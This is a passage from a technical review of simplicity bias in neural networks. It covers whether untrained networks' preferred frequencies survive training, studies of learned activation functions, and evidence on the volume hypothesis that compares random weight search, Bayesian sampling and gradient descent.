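| Coin flips | Long | Almost 1 | 1 |

De Palma and colleagues' lower bound for random ReLU networks is about 0.4√(n/ln n), close to the figure for majority. They infer that parity is exponentially improbable, despite its short description. Parity is the single product of the highest degree, so flipping any bit changes its answer. On long bit strings, a random ReLU network therefore favours functions whose answers seldom change when a few bits flip, the counterpart of low frequency. Many simple functions have this property, but a short description does not make a function probable without it.

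## Whether the preference survives training

Teney and colleagues argue that an untrained network's preference for low or high frequencies survives training, and that the network generalises well when this preference suits the task.

### The argument and its gaps

Their argument has three premises. C stands for one of the complexity scores and F for the target function.

1. Every architecture, together with a distribution of random weights, has a preferred complexity c, and its random networks have this complexity with very high probability.
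2. After training, the network's complexity is g(c), where g is a monotonic function.
3. If |C(F) − g(c₁)| is smaller than |C(F) − g(c₂)|, the architecture with preferred complexity c₁ generalises better than the one with c₂.

The idea of a preferred complexity describes random ReLU networks with two inputs well. Tanh, sine and Gaussian networks have a preferred complexity only at a fixed weight scale, and training changes the weights. On seven-bit strings, even random ReLU networks spread almost evenly over the complexity levels.

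The link between untrained and trained complexity is harder to assess because nobody knows the function g that relates them. The same architecture ends up more complex after fitting a detailed photograph than after fitting a straight line, so g can't depend on the untrained complexity c alone, and each task needs its own g. The premise is only that g is monotonic, which allows g to be constant, so it would hold even if training erased the preference completely.

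Without knowing g, we cannot tell which of two architectures will do better. Suppose their preferred complexities are 2 and 6, and the target's complexity is 5. If training leaves complexity unchanged, the architecture that started at 6 is closer to the target. If training adds 3 to both, they end up at 5 and 9, and the architecture that started at 2 matches the target.

If g increases with c, a weaker prediction is still possible. As the preferred complexity is raised, for example with a prefactor, the trained complexity should approach the target's and then pass it, so accuracy on new examples should rise to a peak and then fall. For a more complex target, the peak should come at a larger prefactor, provided g is similar for both targets.

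### Modular arithmetic

Teney and colleagues tested this on a task whose frequency they could adjust. The input is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15. The network has to answer 1 if the sum of the numbers leaves a remainder of at most M/2 when divided by M, and 0 otherwise. With M = 4, for example, sums of 20, 21 and 22 give 1 and a sum of 23 gives 0. They used M = 10, 7 and 4, for which the answer goes through 1.6, 2.3 and 4 cycles, respectively, as one number in the list goes from 0 to 15.

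ReLU networks with four layers of 128 neurons solved only the version with M = 10. They had enough capacity to fit the training examples perfectly for M = 7 and M = 4, but they failed on new inputs. Some networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations solved all three versions when given the right prefactor, which had to be larger for higher frequencies. For the Gaussian networks, a parabola fitted to accuracy as a function of the prefactor peaked at a larger prefactor with each increase in frequency. This shift was in the predicted direction, but the fit is no evidence that accuracy has a single peak, because a parabola always has exactly one turning point.

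Some activation functions failed at every prefactor. This is a serious problem for the third premise, because changing the prefactor can take a tanh or sine network from very low to very high complexity, so some setting should match the target's complexity. Teney and colleagues accept that such a match helps but is not sufficient. Part of the reason may be that the target repeats regularly, and an average frequency doesn't distinguish a repeating pattern from an irregular one.

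Teney and colleagues use the prefactor to avoid side effects on optimisation, but a prefactor can itself speed up training, as it does in SIREN. In some of their 2025 experiments, they divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by the prefactor. But they used the same learning rate for all the modular arithmetic networks, so changes in the speed or stability of training may account for part of the trend.

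### Colour or digit

Sometimes a simple rule and a complex rule both fit the training data. A network shows shortcut learning if it adopts the simple rule and that rule fails on other data. Teney and colleagues created such a case by adding a band of pixels in a single shade of grey, which they call the colour, to each MNIST digit. The network had to output a number between 0 and 1 proportional to the digit. The shade matched this number in 97% of the training images and was random in the rest. Reading the shade requires only a linear function, while recognising the digit is much harder. In one test set only the shade matched the correct answer, and in another only the digit did.

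With tanh, Gaussian and sine activations, networks with small prefactors learned the colour more easily. As the argument predicts, accuracy on the digit rose with the prefactor, peaked at an intermediate value and then fell. The fall was steepest for sine networks, whose complexity before training also rose fastest with the prefactor.

The accuracies look better than they are. The score is 1 minus the mean absolute error, and the paper treats 0.5 as chance level, but a network that output 0.5 for every image would score about 0.72 if the ten digits were equally common. A score of 0.8 is therefore only modestly better than ignoring the image, although this doesn't change where the peak is.

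### Fitting a picture

Teney and colleagues also trained networks with three layers of 64 neurons to reproduce pictures from some of their pixels, which shows how each network fills the gaps. One picture was the photograph of a cameraman that the Fourier network had failed to complete. On this photograph, networks with ReLU and similar activations smoothed away detail and produced large even areas, though they could produce sharp edges where the training pixels required them. With tanh, Gaussian and sine activations, larger initial weights led to more high-frequency patterns in the finished picture.

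A second picture was the sum of two sine waves at right angles, one with twice the frequency of the other. The networks were trained only on its peaks and troughs, which leave almost all the values in between undetermined. ReLU networks filled the gaps with low frequencies at every initial weight scale, while sine networks tended towards high frequencies.

In separate runs, Teney and colleagues trained networks on a ninth of the pixels in the cameraman image and tracked their Fourier complexity. ReLU networks started with low complexity at every weight scale and became more complex as they fitted the pixels. In tanh, sine and Gaussian networks, the initial weight scale affected complexity before and after training. They conclude that a network departs from its preferred complexity just enough to fit the training points, and that the preference strongly affects its output between those points.

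In one exception, ReLU networks trained on the photograph differed visibly depending on their initial weight scale, although the scale makes almost no difference to the complexity of random ReLU networks. Teney and colleagues suspect that large initial weights make a complex solution hard to reach. If so, optimisation can lead networks with the same preferred complexity to different trained functions, and g depends on more than c and the task.

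### Shuffling the trained weights

Teney and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer of trained networks to find out where the networks' complexity comes from. Shuffling preserves the sizes of the weights but destroys the arrangement learned in training. ReLU networks went back to low complexity. Tanh, sine and Gaussian networks lost some complexity but stayed more complex than before training. Teney and colleagues infer that ReLU networks store complexity in the exact values and connections of their weights, while the other networks store it partly in weight size.

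This is expected from the behaviour of random networks. A shuffled network resembles one whose weights are drawn at random from the distribution of trained weights. If training has made some weights larger, the frequencies rise in a random tanh network but not in a random ReLU network.

The average size of the weights changed little during training, but their distribution went from uniform to long-tailed, with a few very large weights. This can change the frequencies of a wide tanh network, because they depend on the variance of its weights. For example, if the weights start out uniform between −1 and 1, training might raise 5% of them to a size of 5 and shrink the rest to between −0.53 and 0.53. The average size would still be 0.5, but the variance would be four times as large, which is equivalent to doubling α.

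Training can therefore move a tanh network away from its preferred complexity and also change which complexity it prefers. The value of c measured before training describes the initial weight distribution, which the trained network no longer has.

### Whether the initial frequencies are the cause

Ramasinghe, MacDonald and colleagues (2022) explain the link between untrained and trained networks differently in *How You Start Matters for Generalization*. They argue that high frequencies in the initial function cause poor generalisation. Gradient descent corrects low frequencies first, and once the network fits the training points, no error is left to drive further changes, so high frequencies present at the start can remain.

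In support, they proved that the rate at which gradient descent changes a given frequency tends to zero as the frequency goes to infinity. The theorem covers almost any network, including sine and Gaussian ones. But it gives no rate of decline, so it doesn't establish which of two particular frequencies a network will learn first.

Their clearest experiment uses points one unit apart on a wave with half a cycle per unit. A ReLU network starting from ordinary random weights learned this slow wave. The researchers then trained another ReLU network on a wave with five cycles per unit, and afterwards trained it on the same points. It added the slow wave but kept the fast one, so its curve passed through every point but oscillated between them. A Gaussian network also produced a poor curve when it started from Glorot and Bengio's initial weights, but a smooth one when its initial weights were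 small enough to exclude high frequencies.

Nine common image classifiers showed a similar pattern. Since it is hard to give such networks a high-frequency start directly, the researchers first trained them on randomly shuffled labels, then on the correct ones. All nine still fitted the training images perfectly but did worse on new images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 88.2% to 71.6% for VGG16, from 86.7% to 49.3% for ConvMixer and from 86.7% to 80.9% for DenseNet, which lost the least. However, memorising random labels changes much about a network besides its frequencies, so these losses are weaker evidence than the experiment with waves.

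Teney and colleagues reply that the initial and trained frequencies are both effects of the architecture. They trained ReLU and tanh networks on two-dimensional high-frequency waves, then on lower-frequency waves running in another direction. Early in the second stage, the tanh networks kept far more of the high frequencies. When the researchers shuffled the weights between the stages, the ReLU networks showed no trace of the first stage, but the tanh networks still did. With enough further training, the effect of the first stage disappeared in all the networks. Teney and colleagues call these results preliminary, but say that the results disprove the causal claim and that Ramasinghe and colleagues probably stopped training too early.

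That explanation doesn't work for the experiment with points one unit apart. A wave with five cycles per unit has the same value at all those points, so the network can fit them perfectly without removing the wave. Once the error is zero, plain gradient descent stops changing the weights, so longer training won't remove it either. If the second-stage data in the experiment by Teney and colleagues covered the square densely, leftover high frequencies would have caused errors, and training would have removed them in any architecture able to fit the data.

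The claim to have disproved causation is also too strong. Ramasinghe and colleagues changed the initial function while keeping the architecture fixed, and got a different trained function. This is direct evidence that the initial function has a causal effect for training of that length. The fine-tuning experiments show that this effect can wear off. They are also evidence against the idea that initial frequencies explain everything, because ReLU networks lose their initial frequencies much more readily than tanh networks do.

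The two accounts are hard to separate for tanh and Gaussian networks, because weight scale is part of the initialisation and also determines the preferred complexity. Both therefore predict that a Gaussian network with small initial weights will learn a smooth curve.

### How long the initial weights matter

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how long the effect of the initial weight scale lasts. They trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 25 initial weight scales from 0.1 to 2.5. The table gives the difference in test accuracy between the best and worst scales when each training step uses 128 images. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small batch of examples. Adam also adapts the step size for each weight, and weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every step.

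| Training method | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001, 300 passes through the data | 26.5 |
| The same, 5,000 passes | About 26 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong weight decay | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
| Standard recipe: SGD with momentum, learning rate 0.1, weight decay and altered copies of images | 0.0 |

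With SGD at the lowest learning rate, the networks fitted over 99.5% of the training images at every scale, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% down to 58.6%. Fitting the training data therefore doesn't remove the effect of the initial weights, and neither does long training. The standard recipe removed it and gave the highest test accuracy, 94.2%.

Das and colleagues explain this with a network that has just two weights, a and b, and computes abx. When gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, a² and b² change at the same rate, so a² − b² keeps its initial value. Weight decay of strength λ makes this difference shrink as e^(−2λt). The shrinkage therefore depends on λ multiplied by the sum of all the learning rates, rather than on the number of passes through the data. In the ResNet experiments with a learning rate of 0.01, a gap of 17.4 points remained when this product was 0.94, and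 less than one point remained when it was 4.7. Das and colleagues use the formula as a guide and do not claim a theorem for ResNets.

The experiment is less informative about preferred functions than it may seem, because the networks use batch normalisation, which cancels the scale of the weights in the layers it follows. Changing that scale therefore barely changes the initial function, except through layers without normalisation. However, larger weights in the normalised layers slow down training. If these weights are 25 times as large, their gradients are 25 times smaller, and a weight change of a given size also has 25 times less effect on the function. At first, SGD therefore changes the function about 625 times more slowly. Adam mostly compensates for small gradients, so its slowdown is only about 25 times, which may help explain why the initial scale mattered less with Adam.

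Das and colleagues conclude that the preference for simplicity that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from the random network. Their results support this for the initial weights, but they did not compare activation functions. An activation function stays in place throughout training, so its effect can outlast that of the initial weights. Teney and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction. The distinction also implies that a prefactor should set a tanh network's preference more durably than a large initial weight scale.

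Traces of the initial weights can also survive training without affecting accuracy. Li and colleagues found that in an untrained transformer, the largest value in a layer tends to fall in the same few positions for many different inputs, and that these positions depend on the random draw of the weights. They still detected this pattern after training, as a consistent shift between two overlapping distributions. The pattern helps identify a model's random starting point, but it is not evidence that a preferred frequency survived.

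### Activation functions learned for each task

If different tasks need different preferences, ReLU should be a poor choice for some of them. In 2025, Teney and colleagues looked for better activation functions by learning them from data. They defined each function by its values at about 50 points between −5 and 5, joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the function held fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the function to reduce the error on held-out examples. Each round started from new random weights, so the function had to work for more than one network.

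In image classification, learned activation functions were at best slightly more accurate than ReLU on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. A search that started from ReLU ended at a smooth curve very similar to GELU, while one that started from zero ended at wavelets (short bursts of oscillation), which worked about as well. These tasks therefore have more than one good solution, and ReLU is close to one of them.

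The results changed when the same networks had to output the class as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a 7. The table shows accuracy after rounding each output to the nearest class.

| Dataset | ReLU | Learned for this dataset | Learned for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.7% | 79.7% | 57.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 73.9% | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| SVHN | 42.9% | 54.1% | 41.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.1% | 22.6% | 22.6% |

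The learned activation functions were more irregular than those for classification, and the trained networks were more complex than ReLU networks. Accuracy rose with complexity in this version of the task but not in classification. This supports the idea that the best complexity depends on the task, even when the images are the same. The activation function learned for CIFAR-10 made performance on MNIST much worse, so the gains did not come from a generally better activation function.

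However, on SVHN, ReLU networks and networks with learned activation functions had different accuracies at the same complexity. The third premise doesn't cover two architectures that are exactly equally far from the target. But a small change in complexity is unlikely to reverse a clear gap in accuracy, so the more accurate network would probably still do better if it were slightly farther from the target. So complexity can't be the only property of the prior that matters.

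The team also used 16 tabular datasets, such as records of electricity prices, on which neural networks often do worse than decision trees. A decision tree splits the data on one column at a time, so its output can jump when a single value crosses a threshold. ReLU networks were generally less accurate than trees, but a learned activation function or a tanh with a tuned prefactor closed the gap. The best results came from learning a separate function for each column and applying it before the first layer. Like trees, these networks had sharp boundaries parallel to the axes. Accuracy peaked at different levels of complexity on different datasets, and on some of them ReLU's low complexity worked quite well.

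For one of these datasets, Teney and colleagues randomly changed the weights of trained networks. Altered versions of the most accurate network were usually much more complex than the trained one, so high complexity was common near its trained weights. This is better evidence that the architecture had an influence than the complexity of the trained function alone, which may just reflect the data.

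They then returned to shortcut learning with images that combined an MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 picture, both of which indicated the correct class. A ReLU network relied only on the digit and did no better than chance when only the picture was informative. With learned activation functions, the network could be made to rely more on either the digit or the picture. The outer loop learned these functions from held-out examples in which only one of the two was informative, so someone had to decide in advance which one the network should use. With enough training, the networks still came to rely mainly on the simpler digit, so training had to stop early to preserve the activation function's effect.

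The largest gains were on 22 algorithmic tasks, such as adding two numbers and finding the remainder after dividing by 27. On such tasks, networks often fit the training examples long before they succeed on new ones, which is called grokking. With a learned, sine-like function, networks learned this addition task about ten times faster than with ReLU, and the delay almost disappeared. A single function learned on all 22 tasks reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. Some networks with learned functions later got worse on new examples, which did not happen with ReLU. The researchers could not explain this.

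### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from small, fully connected networks. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied CLIP, OpenAI's family of models that match images with text. In some versions they replaced ReLU with a smoother function, and in others they changed the scale in layer normalisation. Teney and colleagues' total-variation measure showed no consistent trend. In one model, it stayed between 0.31 and 0.32 as they made the activation function smoother.

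Chang and colleagues therefore compared the model's sensitivity to low and high image frequencies. In the same model, the ratio of the two rose steadily from 1.59 to 2.42. Fine-tuned models with a higher ratio did better on images from unfamiliar sources, while those with a lower ratio better resisted images altered to fool them. These results are consistent with the idea that the best preference depends on the task. However, they only indirectly support the argument about preferred complexity, because the ratio measures sensitivity to detail within images and does not directly show how quickly the model's output varies.

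In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extended the search for activation functions to small transformers based on GPT-2. They learned replacements for GELU and for softmax, the function that turns attention scores into proportions, then froze them and trained new models from scratch. The new models learned decimal addition and nested arithmetic two to three times faster. On some tasks, the results also varied much less between random starting points.

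Most of these gains were specific to one task. A function learned for one algorithmic task often made a transformer perform worse than the standard version on another task, except when the two were closely related, such as addition with the digits in normal or reversed order.

On language, the gains were small but transferred well between datasets. For simple children's stories, the best replacements changed next-token prediction accuracy by −0.1 to +2.4 percentage points, depending on model size. The advantage shrank as training went on. Gains were somewhat larger on computer code than on ordinary text. Replacing GELU helped most, while models with softmax replaced at best barely matched the standard model.

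These comparisons measure speed and accuracy, not the complexity of the learned functions. They support the claim that different tasks need different architectures, but do not test whether a match in complexity explains the gains. Teney and colleagues also note that their models are tiny by current standards and that the differences may vanish with more data.

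## Whether the prior explains generalisation

Even if an untrained network's preference survives training, the training algorithm could still be the main reason networks predict well. Valle Pérez and colleagues argued in 2018 that the prior over functions matters more. Their claim has four steps:

1. Random weights give simple functions far more often than complex ones.
2. The functions people want networks to learn are mostly simple.
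3. So most weight settings that fit the training data also predict new examples well.
4. Gradient descent finds each function roughly in proportion to the volume of weight space that produces it.

Researchers call step 3 the volume hypothesis. It concerns only weights and data, so it could be true even if step 4 were false. Good solutions would then be common, but gradient descent might find them for some other reason. If the hypothesis is false, gradient descent must be selecting unusually good solutions. In 2025, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* described it as an open question whether the hypothesis holds for wide and deep networks.

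### Bayes' rule with six inputs

There are 2⁶ = 64 functions that assign a label of 0 or 1 to each of six inputs in a row. We can write each function as a string, such as 000111, and use the number of switches between neighbouring labels as a stand-in for frequency. If the prior makes a function four times less probable for every switch, 000111 has a prior probability of 4.1% and 010101 has 0.016%.

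The training set S consists of the first, third and fourth inputs, with labels 0, 0 and 1. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a function f after seeing these labels:

P(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S).

P(S|f) is 1 if f fits all three labels and 0 otherwise. The rule therefore discards the functions that don't fit, which leaves eight, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.

| Function | Switches | Posterior, tilted prior | Posterior, uniform prior |
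|---|---|---|---|
| 000111 | 1 | 60.2% | 12.5% |
| 000110 | 2 | 15.1% | 12.5% |
| 000100 | 2 | 15.1% | 12.5% |
| 000101 | 3 | 3.8% | 12.5% |
| 010111 | 3 | 3.8% | 12.5% |
| 010110 | 4 | 0.9% | 12.5% |
| 010100 | 4 | 0.9% | 12.5% |
| 010101 | 5 | 0.2% | 12.5% |

If the target is 000111, a function drawn from the tilted posterior labels 81% of the three unseen inputs correctly on average, compared with 50% under the uniform prior, which is the same as guessing. If the target is instead 010101, which fits the same training labels, the average accuracy is 31% under the tilted prior and still 50% under the uniform prior. Step 3 therefore depends on step 2, because no prior can make most fitting functions accurate for every target.

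In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) similarly argue that whether a function generalises well depends on the target, so whether "good" weights occupy a large volume depends on the target as well as the network and training set. They regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of the preference for simple functions.

The same reasoning shows how much data a prior needs. A function that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs has a chance of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of fitting n random examples. The target always fits. If its prior probability is p, the functions with error above ε have an expected posterior probability of at most

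(1 − ε)ⁿ / p.

For p = 2⁻³⁰ and ε = 10%, 230 examples are enough to bring this below 5%. A uniform prior over all functions on N possible inputs has p = 2⁻ᴺ, so the bound requires more than six examples per input. Pakman and colleagues credit Berchenko and, separately, Buzaglo and colleagues with making arguments of this kind in 2024.

### Random search for fitting weights

The most direct test of step 3 is to draw random weights, keep only the networks that fit the training data, and measure how well they predict. This samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) used this method, calling it "guess and check", and found accuracy on new examples comparable to SGD's. The paper also tested Pattern Search, which improves the weights step by step without gradients. Its success suggests that gradients are unnecessary for generalisation,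 but it is weaker evidence about volume because it does not draw weights at random.

Chiang and colleagues drew each weight between −1 and 1 for LeNet, a small convolutional image classifier with more than 10,000 weights. The tasks had two classes, such as two MNIST digits, and between 2 and 32 training images. Larger training sets are impractical. If each guess at the weights had an even chance of labelling each image correctly, fitting 32 images would take about four billion guesses, and every extra image would double that.

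Teney and colleagues found that random search also works for an ordinary perceptron but fails for their Fourier network. They add that the success does not depend on the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises, because they got the same result with squared error as with cross-entropy. They conclude that it depends on how weights map to functions, and suggest that "loss landscapes" is a slightly misleading name for the cause. Their result supports step 3 because changing the prior changed the outcome. However, they overstate this when they say that simple functions generalise as long as they fit. In the example above, 000111 is simple and fits, but it is wrong on two of the three unseen inputs if the target is 010101.

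### Gradient descent compared with Bayesian sampling

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested step 4. They treated two networks as the same function if their labels matched on every test example. For each task they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starting weights, stopped each one when it first fitted all the training examples, and counted how often each function appeared. They then estimated how often random sampling would give the same functions, using the Gaussian process that describes very wide networks.

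The two probabilities were strongly correlated for fully connected, convolutional and LSTM networks, for images, film reviews and radar data from the ionosphere, and for Adam and several other variants of SGD. The Bayesian probabilities of functions that fit the training data varied over hundreds of powers of ten, and gradient descent nearly always found functions from the tiny group with the highest probabilities. The researchers conclude that the prior is the main, "first order" cause of generalisation and that the choice of optimiser, batch size and learning rate has "second order" effects.

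On such a wide scale, a close correlation can hide differences that matter in practice. Suppose only two functions are likely, one with 2% error and the other with 6%. If random sampling finds each function half of the time and gradient descent finds the better one 95% of the time, the two methods' probabilities for each function differ by at most a factor of ten. But the average error is 4% for random sampling and 2.2% for gradient descent.

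The method has other limits. With squared error, the comparison covered only functions that both methods found, so it would miss a function that was common under one and absent under the other. Mingard and colleagues used fairly wide networks to keep the Gaussian approximation close, but they cite Wenzel and others, who found larger differences when sampling finite-width networks. For functions of seven bits, Mingard and colleagues (2023) also found that gradient descent closely matched an exact calculation for the wide-network Gaussian process.

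### Randomly sampled networks that do worse

Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the random search in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and found that the earlier comparison had put SGD at a disadvantage. They trained LeNet to tell the digit 0 from the digit 7 using 16 images, and collected 2,000 networks that fit those images from each method. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had used, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and random search 82.8%. With smaller, standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%.

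The large weights hinder SGD by making the outputs large. As soon as an image is on the correct side of the boundary, its cross-entropy loss and gradient are close to zero. Training then practically stops while the boundary is still close to some of the training images. With smaller weights, the loss remains large enough to keep pushing the boundary away from the images.

These networks use ReLU and have no biases, so rescaling a layer's weights leaves every predicted label unchanged, and smaller weights don't help random search. With tanh or sine, a smaller weight scale would change which functions random search finds, and possibly its accuracy.

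Peleg and Hein then used the networks found by random search as starting points for SGD. These networks already made no training errors, but further training almost always improved their accuracy on new images, to about the level of networks trained from ordinary random weights. Better solutions therefore existed but made up only a small part of the weights that fit the training data, which contradicts the strong form of the volume hypothesis.

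Even so, the prior was enough for random search to beat the 50% accuracy expected from guessing by about 33 points, and SGD added another 13 or 14. SGD looks more important when measured by errors, because it reduced the error rate from 17.2% to 3.7%. Mingard and colleagues (2023) distinguish the question of why networks with so many weights generalise at all from how to make a good network better. The prior gives a plausible answer to the first question here, but a drop in errors of more than three quarters is hard to dismiss as a minor improvement.

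Wider networks did better when trained with SGD, but those found by random search performed about the same at every width. The chance that a random network fits the training data also stayed about the same, which agrees with the finding that width has little effect on which functions random weights produce. The improvement must therefore come from SGD. Peleg and Hein attribute it to larger margins, where the decision boundary lies farther from the images.

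Chiang and colleagues concluded that random search also improves with width. They divided each network's outputs by the product of the sizes of its weight matrices, then compared networks with similar loss. Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope they measured on the data, and found that accuracy at a given loss fell with width. Since the result depends on the choice of scaling, the plain average accuracy is a safer measure.

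Adding layers made networks found by random search generalise worse, while those trained with SGD generalised the same or worse. Deep networks were also less likely to fit the training data by chance, which Peleg and Hein take as a sign that their functions are more complex. But random ReLU networks without biases approach a constant as depth grows, and a nearly constant network usually gives every image the same label, so it cannot fit two classes even though its function is simple. The few deep networks that do fit may have to place the boundary among the narrow ripples that remain, which could also explain their poor predictions.

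### More training data

Pakman and colleagues suggest that the results conflict because the studies used different amounts of data. Random search cannot handle hundreds of images, so they estimated the volumes with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. They restricted every weight to −1 or 1, so each volume is a count of networks.

The algorithm walks through the weights, usually flipping between three and nine at a time. It keeps an estimate g of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy, and accepts a move with probability

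min(1, g(current) / g(proposed)).

The algorithm always accepts moves towards rarer combinations but often rejects moves towards more common ones. After each step, it raises its estimate of how common the current combination is, which makes a return less likely. Once it has visited all combinations about equally often, it repeats the process with smaller increases to refine the estimates. The longest run took 645 hours.

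The base network has one convolutional layer, a hidden layer of 64 neurons and about 76,000 weights. The deeper version has a second convolutional layer, and the wider one has 128 hidden neurons. All three use ReLU and sort images into ten classes. The table first gives test accuracy for random sampling, which is the most common accuracy among sampled networks that fit every training image. It then gives test accuracy for gradient descent on the whole training set at once.

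| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% / 58.8% | 62.1% / 76.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% / 53.6% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 65.6% / 71.0% |
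| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% / 61.2% | 62.0% / 77.5% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

The advantage of gradient descent fell from 21–30 points with 30 images to 5–14 points with 600. With small batches, it fell from 17–27 points to 7–12. The advantage shrank in all 12 comparisons between 30 and 300 images, but grew again in 4 of them between 300 and 600.

The trend is less clear in the ratio of errors. For the base network on MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent when both used 30 images, and 2.2 times as many when both used 600. As the number of images grew, this ratio rose for all three networks on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. The gap on MNIST therefore shrank partly because both methods made fewer errors.

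Some narrowing is also expected without step 4. With more data, fewer functions with a large error still fit, so any two methods that fit the data must become more similar. Pakman and colleagues found that test accuracies among fitting networks clustered more tightly as the training set grew. This shows that the choice between fitting solutions matters less with more data, but not that gradient descent chooses them in proportion to their volume.

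The comparison is also unusual because each weight could take only two values. Pakman and colleagues had to train with BinaryConnect, a method for binary weights, and some of its results varied by several points between runs. Random sampling did better in wider networks, unlike in Peleg and Hein's experiments. Pakman and colleagues attribute such differences to the particular networks and datasets, and acknowledge that their networks differ from typical ones, which have continuous weights.

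### Volumes in networks with continuous weights

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, used simulation methods from molecular physics to estimate entropy in networks with continuous weights on four tasks. Entropy here is the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss and test performance. Among networks with low training loss, those in the largest volume matched or outperformed networks trained with SGD. This supports step 3 more strongly than random search does, and Pakman and colleagues attribute the difference to larger training sets.

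The selection rule may matter too. Random search accepts any network that labels all the training images correctly, even if the boundary almost touches one of them. Requiring a low training loss is stricter, because the outputs must also be well on the correct side. If the weights can't grow freely to enlarge the outputs, a low loss favours networks with wider margins, which Peleg and Hein found in networks trained with SGD.

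The published version (2026) reports that high-entropy networks have a larger advantage when they are narrow. In one example, the advantage faded at a width of 1,000. This fits Peleg and Hein's finding that extra width helps SGD but not random sampling, and it makes the result harder to apply to large modern networks.

### A guarantee for random fitting weights

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that random fitting weights can generalise in deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. They consider a network with D layers of W neurons and draw its weights uniformly from those within a fixed range that fit n training examples to a chosen precision. If a smaller network with d layers of w neurons can represent the target closely enough, the probability of a wrong prediction on a new input is at most about

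wdWD / n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. A prediction counts as wrong if it misses the target by more than the chosen precision.

The proof uses the fact that a large network can contain a small one in many ways. Suppose a small network with w neurons in each layer can compute the target. In each layer of the large network, only the roughly wW weights entering those neurons have to be close to particular values, while the other weights can vary freely. Over D layers, that constrains about wWD weights out of W²D. The logarithm of the target's prior probability p is therefore roughly −wWD, and the earlier bound (1 − ε)ⁿ/p gives an error of about wWD/n. The extra factor of d allows for small errors in the weights, which can grow from layer to layer.

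For a target that needs 3 layers of 10 neurons inside a network with 10 layers of 1,000, wdWD is 300,000, while the network has about 10 million weights. The bound therefore grows much more slowly than the number of weights, but it is still far too loose to explain success with a few hundred images.

A version of the theorem for noisy data allows some training labels to be wrong, though the network must still fit them. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong and depth grows with the amount of data, the error is at most about Wε, again leaving out logarithms. At a width of 1,000, this guarantees nothing unless fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong. The theorem supports step 3 for targets that a small network can represent, but it leaves step 4 open because Madhow and Wang do not analyse gradient descent.

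### Results that vary the activation function

Most of this evidence cannot show whether the activation function matters, because the studies never changed it.

| Study | Activation functions | Steps it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | No comparison | 3 |
| Teney and colleagues, random search | Ordinary perceptron against the Fourier network | 3 |
| Mingard and colleagues (2020) | No comparison | 4 |
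| Peleg and Hein | ReLU only | 3 and 4 |
| Pakman and colleagues | ReLU only | 3 and 4 |
| Yang and colleagues | Swish in one task, no comparison | 3 |
| Madhow and Wang | ReLU only | 3 |
| Mingard and colleagues (2023) | tanh at several weight scales, and ReLU | 1, 3 and 4 |

The tanh study is the closest to a proper test, because it weakened the preference for simplicity while keeping the architecture fixed. Mingard and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier work could not change this preference much, so some other property of the networks might have caused the good predictions. The Fourier network is a more extreme comparison, but it also fixes the input weights. Its failure therefore shows that the prior matters, but does not isolate the effect of the activation function.

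Madhow and Wang's argument suggests how activation functions could differ. A single sine neuron with a large weight produces a wave with many periods, whereas a ReLU network with one hidden layer needs about one kink for every turn, so it must be much larger to produce a fast wave. If a similar theorem held for sine networks, one with weights drawn at random from those that fit the training data might need far less data than a ReLU network to learn such a wave.

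One could test this by running random search on tanh and sine networks at several weight scales and training the same networks with gradient descent. For a simple target, the volume hypothesis predicts that random search will become less accurate as the weights grow. If step 4 is right, the trained networks should lose accuracy similarly, after allowing for the effect of large weights on training speed. Peleg and Hein's ReLU networks cannot be used for this test, because changing their weight scale does not affect the results of random search.
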